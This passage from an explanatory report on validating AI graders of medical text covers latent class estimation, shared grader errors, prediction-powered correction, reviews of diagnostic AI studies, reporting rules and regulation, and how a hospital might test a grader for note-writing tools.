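- If it is faulty, the probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. Multiplying by the 20% of summaries that are faulty gives 0.0256.
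- If it is sound, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Multiplying by the 80% that are sound gives 0.0072.

The summary is therefore faulty with probability 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 0.0072) = 0.78. After doing this for every summary, the program uses the probabilities to recalculate each grader's error rates. If a grader often passes summaries that are probably faulty, its estimated sensitivity falls and its verdicts count for less in the next round. The program repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

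With only two graders, such as a clinician and an AI grader, one set of texts isn't enough to estimate their error rates. There are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of faulty texts), but the table of the two graders' verdicts gives only three independent numbers. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second population in which the disease is more or less common. Here, that would be a second set of texts with a different share of faulty ones. It adds one unknown, that share, and three independent numbers, which makes six of each.

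This method works only if each grader is equally accurate in both populations, an assumption that Johnson, Su and Gardner (2004) state in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy and Prevalence Inferences Based on Joint and Sequential Testing*. Using doctors' summaries as one population and machine-written summaries as the other would violate this assumption if an AI grader is more lenient towards machine-written text. Summaries by one AI system from two hospitals would be safer.

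*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the method on data where the true answers were known. On census-type income data, the estimated shares of high earners were close to the real ones. On another dataset, the real shares fell outside the estimated ranges for both populations.

### How shared bias misleads the model

Both models also assume that graders' mistakes are independent once the truth about a text is known. AI graders that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes. This can be a serious problem, as in an invented case where 200 of 1,000 summaries are dangerous. Two AI graders always agree with each other, and flag 100 dangerous summaries and 20 safe ones. A clinician, whose mistakes are independent of theirs, flags 160 dangerous summaries and 40 safe ones.

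| | True value | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are dangerous | 20% | 12% |
| Dangerous summaries each AI grader flags | 50% | 100% |
| Safe summaries each AI grader flags | 2.5% | 0% |
| Dangerous summaries the clinician flags | 80% | 67.5% |
| Safe summaries the clinician flags | 5% | 13.5% |

If mistakes were independent, two graders could agree on all 1,000 summaries only if neither made any mistakes. The model therefore estimates that the AI graders are perfect and treats their verdicts as the truth. It gives the clinician the lowest accuracy estimate, even though the clinician is by far the best at finding dangerous summaries. The researchers could not detect this error from the data, because the model fits the verdicts exactly.

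Real AI graders don't agree this completely, but they share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The material wasn't medical, and the reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent mistakes would have produced less than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent graders that would carry the same information:

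9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared mistakes. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and on one of two datasets, models from the same family shared no more errors than models from different families.

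Statistical models can allow for shared mistakes, but they need more information. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* states that the classical versions need at least four tests. With fewer, researchers have to supply assumptions about accuracy. Adding more AI graders can't replace this information. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if AI models' errors may depend on one another in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with any share of faulty texts from 0% to 100%.

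Outside evidence about the graders narrows the range. In the example above, the AI graders flag 12% of summaries. Suppose a test with planted errors shows that they flag at least 50% of dangerous summaries and accept at least 97% of safe ones. The formulas that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive then put the share of dangerous summaries between (0.12 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.97 ≈ 9% and 0.12 / 0.50 = 24%. This range is wide, but it includes the true value of 20%, which the latent class estimate missed.

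### Correcting AI grades with a sample of clinicians' grades

A hospital may simply want to know what its clinicians would say about thousands of texts they don't have time to read. Prediction-powered inference estimates this from a large set of AI grades and a small set of texts that clinicians have graded too:

corrected estimate = AI average on the large set + (clinicians' average − AI average on the small set)

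Suppose an AI grader passes 80% of 1,000 texts. On 100 further texts, it passes 82% and clinicians pass 70%. The AI grader is too lenient by 12 percentage points on the small set, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 80% + (70% − 82%) = 68%.

The uncertainty has two sources, the AI grades on the large set and the differences between clinicians and the AI grader on the small one:

variance = (variance of AI grades) / 1,000 + (variance of differences) / 100

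The AI grades have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The variance of the differences depends on how often the AI grader and the clinicians disagree. In the simplest case, the AI grader passes all 70 texts that the clinicians pass and 12 more. The difference is −1 for 12 texts and 0 for 88, which gives a variance of 0.12 − 0.12² = 0.1056. Dividing each variance by the number of texts it is based on and adding the results gives 0.00016 + 0.001056 = 0.001216. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 68% ± 7, or about 61% to 75%.

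The clinicians' 100 grades alone would give 70% ± 9. To reach ±7 without the AI grader, clinicians would have to grade about 170 texts, about 70 more than they need to with its 1,000 grades. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the AI grader is no more capable than the model whose texts it grades, no correction can reduce the number of trusted human grades needed by more than half.

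The saving disappears if clinicians and the AI grader disagree often. Suppose clinicians fail 17 texts that the AI grader passes and pass 5 that it fails. The averages are still 70% and 82%, and the corrected estimate is still 68%, but the margin grows to ±9, so the AI grades add nothing to the clinicians' 100 grades. In this example, the correction is worthwhile only if clinicians and the AI grader disagree on fewer than about 21 texts in 100. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also considers a refined version, PPI++, which gives AI grades less weight when they predict the human grades poorly.

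Another correction uses the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates by treating human verdicts as the truth. In the simplest case above, the AI grader passes all the texts clinicians pass and 12 of the 30 they fail, or 40%. If clinicians would pass a share θ of the large set, the AI grader should pass θ + 0.4 × (1 − θ). Setting this equal to 0.80 gives θ = 67%, close to the other estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. This AI grader fails 60% of the texts clinicians fail and none that they pass, so a hospital that tolerates a 35% failure rate by its clinicians' standards should tolerate only 0.6 × 35% = 21% by the AI grader's.

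All these corrections require clinicians to grade a random sample of the same kind of document, with no change to the AI model or its prompt. A comparison of human and machine text needs a separate correction for each. Suppose the AI grader is too lenient by 4 points with doctors' summaries and by 20 with machine-written ones. Subtracting the average of 12 from both would still leave the machine-written summaries with an unearned 16-point advantage. But splitting 100 clinician grades equally between the two groups would widen the margin of error from ±7 points to about ±10 for each.

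The clinicians' mistakes also carry over into the estimate from prediction-powered inference. If they wrongly failed 10 of the 100 texts, the correct pass rate on the small set was 80%, and the corrected estimate should have been 80% + (80% − 82%) = 78%. Grading another 100,000 texts with the AI model would make the 68% estimate slightly more precise but leave it 10 points too low.

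## What the disagreement means for validation studies, hospitals and regulators

AI grades already support some of the best-known claims about medical AI, including OpenAI's claim that its models outperform doctors on HealthBench. A biased or error-prone grader could distort such claims. The extent of the distortion depends on the kind of judgment the grading required, the size of the reported difference, and whether clinicians checked the grades.

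### Who scored the answers in recent studies

Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests before it gives a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians using reference works and 22% for physicians without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

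An AI grader decided which diagnoses were correct. It scored each one from 1 to 5 against the known answer, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct, according to *SDBench*, the project website of Nori, Daswani and colleagues. According to their earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the grader was OpenAI's o3, which had the full case file and a rubric written by physicians. A score of 4 meant that the diagnosis missed some detail but the omission would hardly change the patient's treatment.

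Microsoft's own physicians then graded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 by human doctors. Their agreement with the AI grader had a kappa of 0.70 on the system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the doctors'. They disagreed with it on five of the 112 diagnoses, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

The check was a weak test of whether the grader would accept wrong diagnoses from the system, a mistake that would inflate the system's score. With five disagreements in all, those two kappas are possible only if the physicians rejected just four or five of the system's 56 diagnoses, so the grader had very few chances to make that mistake. Self-preference was also possible because the system's main version, like the grader, ran on o3, although most of the observed errors went against the system.

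Even so, a grader that errs on about 5% of diagnoses can't account for a lead of 47 points. Style can have little influence on the verdict either, because the grader compares a short diagnosis with a known answer. Smaller differences are less certain. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the difficult cases, and the grader's errors could easily produce or hide a gap of two points. The 2025 preprint did not include the emergency cases, so its 112 checks don't show how accurate the grader is on them.

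An AI model also simulated the hospital. It answered questions, supplied test results, and made up plausible results for tests that the published case didn't mention. In the preprint, physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Another 2026 *Science* study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), compared a model with physicians on 76 emergency department cases. According to the medical reference service epocrates, blinded reviewers judged the model's triage diagnosis correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases (51) and the physicians' in 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42). If the reviewers had judged a handful of cases differently, the model's lead would have shrunk noticeably, so a study with human graders also needs to report how well the graders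 agreed.

Other projects use an AI grader for only part of the scoring. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article about the diagnostic agent Dr. CaBot, describes a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judged lists of possible diagnoses and doctors judged the agent's reasoning. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decided whether a predicted diagnosis matched the reference on one benchmark. On another, the researchers used a published list of acceptable terms, which is cruder but can be checked by anyone.

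All of these AI graders had a correct diagnosis to compare with. Claims about notes, messages and treatment plans have no correct answer to check against, and those are the texts on which clinicians and AI graders have reached opposite verdicts.

### Clinicians write the criteria, and an AI grader applies them

Clinicians can supply an anchor by writing down what a good text should contain in each case. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded appointments into chart updates. Twenty clinicians wrote criteria for 823 cases, 736 of them from real appointments, and an AI grader applied the criteria to notes from seven versions of the tool. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, paid for the study and employs several of the researchers.

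For each case, two clinicians each independently compared three to five notes, marked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. The AI grader then scored the best and worst notes three times each. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. A rubric that gave the best note 80, 84 and 82 and the worst note 60, 71 and 65 would pass.

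Shah and colleagues report a median gap of 82.9% between the best and worst notes as evidence that the rubrics work. But they calculated it only for the 3,060 of 5,797 rubrics that passed the test, and passing guarantees a gap in the right direction. The test also used the same notes the clinicians looked at while writing the rubrics. And if the gap is in points out of 100, half of the worst notes scored below about 17, so most graders could probably have told them from the best ones.

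OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for every case, at a cost of about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. The researchers ranked ten notes per case by each rubric and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed.

| | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians' rubrics | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| A clinician's rubric and o3's | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

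Shah and colleagues conclude that o3's rubrics came to match clinicians' rubrics partly because the notes had improved so much that they were hard to rank, and partly because the AI rubrics had improved. The second explanation can't be right as stated, because o3 wrote one rubric per case and the researchers used it unchanged for every version of the tool. On average, the clinicians' agreement with each other fell by about 0.12 and their agreement with o3 rose by about 0.06, so two-thirds of the convergence came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

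The same AI grader also applied both clinicians' rubrics. If it favoured long notes, it would do so under both rubrics, and the two rankings would agree more than the clinicians might. The figures in the table therefore describe agreement between rubrics, not between clinicians who had read the notes.

Even when clinicians write the criteria, the AI grader decides whether a note meets each one, including a broad criterion on overall completeness that every rubric had to contain. Errors that nobody anticipated are also a problem, as with HealthBench. Hyperscribe's rubrics award points but never deduct them. For example, a simplified rubric might give 5 points for the right dose of furosemide, 3 for advice on daily weighing and 2 for a follow-up appointment. A note that meets all three criteria but invents a penicillin allergy would score 100%, while one that omits only the appointment would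 score 80%.

*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark, has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and uses two AI graders. GPT-5.1 gives the main scores, and a small Qwen model trained on more than 50,000 physician verdicts serves as a check. The Qwen model's verdicts match physicians' more closely, but the researchers preferred a main grader that had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels.

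Physicians also set the pass mark. They answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians found that the answers met an average of 10.19 criteria out of 30. An AI model's answer therefore earns nothing unless it meets at least ten. From there, credit rises in equal steps:

credit = (criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria gets zero, one that meets ten gets 5%, and one that meets twenty gets 52%. This stops a model from earning points for scattered details when its answer leaves out most of what matters. But the physicians' answers met a median of nine criteria, so at least half of them would have scored zero.

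The pass mark also doesn't suit the main grader, because the threshold of ten comes from physicians' verdicts and GPT-5.1 grades more strictly than they do. An answer that physicians would credit with eleven criteria might get only nine from GPT-5.1 and lose all its credit. The criteria also count equally, so a dangerous recommendation can lower the score by as little as an omitted courtesy does. The researchers leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

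### Reporting standards and regulation

Under TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for healthcare studies of language models, researchers should report the assessors' qualifications, the instructions they were given and how well they agreed whenever scoring requires judgement. They should also describe the people or models that labelled any data. A study that followed the guideline would therefore disclose its AI grader, but the guideline has no procedure for validating one and sets no minimum agreement with clinicians.

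The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that companies explain how they established the reference standard and how uncertain it is. If clinicians supplied the reference, companies should describe the grading protocol, how they settled disagreements, and how much the clinicians' grades varied. The draft does not address AI graders, so it leaves open when their verdicts could serve as the reference.

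The FDA may never review much of the software in this field. American law excludes many administrative and record-keeping programs from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice. A tool that only drafts notes can therefore reach a hospital without any regulator having reviewed its validation study.

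The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. Developers must test such systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, state their accuracy in the instructions for use, and design them so that people can oversee them and override their output. The Act contains no rules on AI graders and doesn't specify who should supply the reference standard. It requires human oversight of the system in use but not of how its tests are scored, so a developer could satisfy the requirement by having a doctor sign every note, even if an AI grader alone had scored the notes in the validation study.

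### A hospital chooses a note-writing tool

A hospital therefore often has to check the AI grader itself. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two tools that draft notes from recorded appointments. It wants an AI grader to look for serious errors, such as a wrong dose or an invented allergy, because its clinicians can't read thousands of trial notes.

Clinicians should grade a random sample of notes from each tool, drawn from every department that will use it. They also need the recording or transcript, since a note that omits a symptom can look good on its own. If the hospital also wants to know whether the tools write better notes than its doctors do, the sample must include doctors' notes, and the clinicians grading them should not know which notes came from doctors and which from a tool.

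It isn't enough for clinicians to check the notes that the AI grader flags. That would show how many flags are false alarms, but the errors it missed are all in the other notes. The number of errors that clinicians confirm, rather than the number of notes they read, determines how precisely the hospital can estimate the share of errors missed. For a miss rate of about 10%, close to the best result in Essen, and a margin of five percentage points either way at 95% confidence:

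errors needed = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If the AI grader missed 14 of 138 confirmed errors, the hospital could say that the grader's miss rate is probably between about 5% and 15%. Finding that many errors takes a lot of reading. The table assumes one error per faulty note and ten minutes per note.

| Notes with a serious error | Notes to read | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,380 | 230 hours |
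| 5% | 2,760 | 460 hours |
| 2% | 6,900 | 1,150 hours |

Having a second reader confirm each verdict would nearly double the time. If the AI grader might miss more errors in one tool's notes than in the other's, the hospital needs 138 errors from each tool to test the grader, and these are harder to collect when the tools make fewer errors.

Reading all the flagged notes and only some of the others saves time but makes the estimated miss rate less precise. Suppose the AI grader flags 600 of 4,000 notes, and clinicians confirm 270 errors among them. They then read a random tenth of the remaining 3,400 notes and find three more errors, which suggests the AI missed about 30. The clinicians have read 940 notes instead of 4,000, and the estimated miss rate is 30 / 300, or 10%. But that estimate depends on just three notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%. Planting 138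 errors would be quicker still, if the hospital can make them realistic.

Several clinicians should grade each note in a smaller set, so that the hospital can report clear and disputed cases separately. In this invented example, three clinicians graded the same 300 notes as pass or fail, and the table shows how often each of two AI graders matched the majority.

| | First AI grader | Second AI grader |
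|---|---|---|
| 210 unanimous notes | 200 (95%) | 180 (86%) |
| 90 disputed notes | 50 (56%) | 70 (78%) |
| All 300 notes | 250 (83%) | 250 (83%) |

The two AI graders have identical overall figures, but the first contradicted all three clinicians on only ten notes, while the second did so on 30. Someone should reread each of those notes, because either the AI grader made a clear mistake or all three clinicians missed something. With larger panels, the hospital could group texts as Pakull and colleagues did in their audit, into those with up to 60% agreement, those with more than 60% but not full agreement, and those with unanimous agreement.

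Pakull and colleagues also recommend basing the thresholds for using an AI grader on how it affects decisions. Here, the hospital would choose between the tools twice on the same sample, once using the clinicians' grades and once using the AI grader's. If the two choices differ, a high agreement statistic does not justify relying on the AI grader for this decision.

The hospital must retest the AI grader when its model, prompt or rubric changes. It can rerun the grader on notes that clinicians have already graded, which takes little of their time. When the note-writing tool changes, clinicians have to grade fresh notes, because the old ones don't contain the new version's mistakes. They also have to grade fresh examples for a new department, language or type of document. Checking a small random sample every month would help catch changes that the supplier didn't announce.

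### Comparing versions, flagging notes and approving them

How much of this testing the hospital needs depends on what it will use the AI grader for. The least demanding use is comparing two versions of the same tool, because the AI grader only has to rank them correctly. Clinicians can check the ranking by choosing the better note in pairs, with one note from each version, without knowing which version produced which note.

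The size of the difference matters too. Hyperscribe's first four versions had median scores between 83.3% and 84.0%, too close to rank confidently, while the next three scored about 95%. The jump coincided with new underlying models, which can change a tool's style as well as its accuracy, so a check by clinicians is most useful at such a point. Comparing suppliers, or a tool with a doctor, needs more evidence because the AI grader may favour one kind of writing.

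If the AI grader flags notes for review, the hospital needs to know what share of errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises. Some misses are tolerable as long as a clinician still reads every note before signing it, but clinicians may come to skim the notes without a flag. The hospital should measure how many errors get past both the grader and the clinician, because a flagging system that makes clinicians careless could let through more errors than having no system.

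Using an AI grader to approve notes that nobody will read requires the strongest evidence. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 notes a month and 5% contain a serious error. A grader that misses 10% of those 500 faulty notes would let 50 into patients' records every month. If the 10% estimate came from a test on 138 confirmed errors, a true miss rate of 15% would still be within the margin of error, and 75 faulty notes would get through each month.

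The hospital can also audit the approved notes directly. If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen approved notes and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, they would have to read about 3,000 approved notes and find no serious errors. The result would hold only for that version of the tool and the grader.
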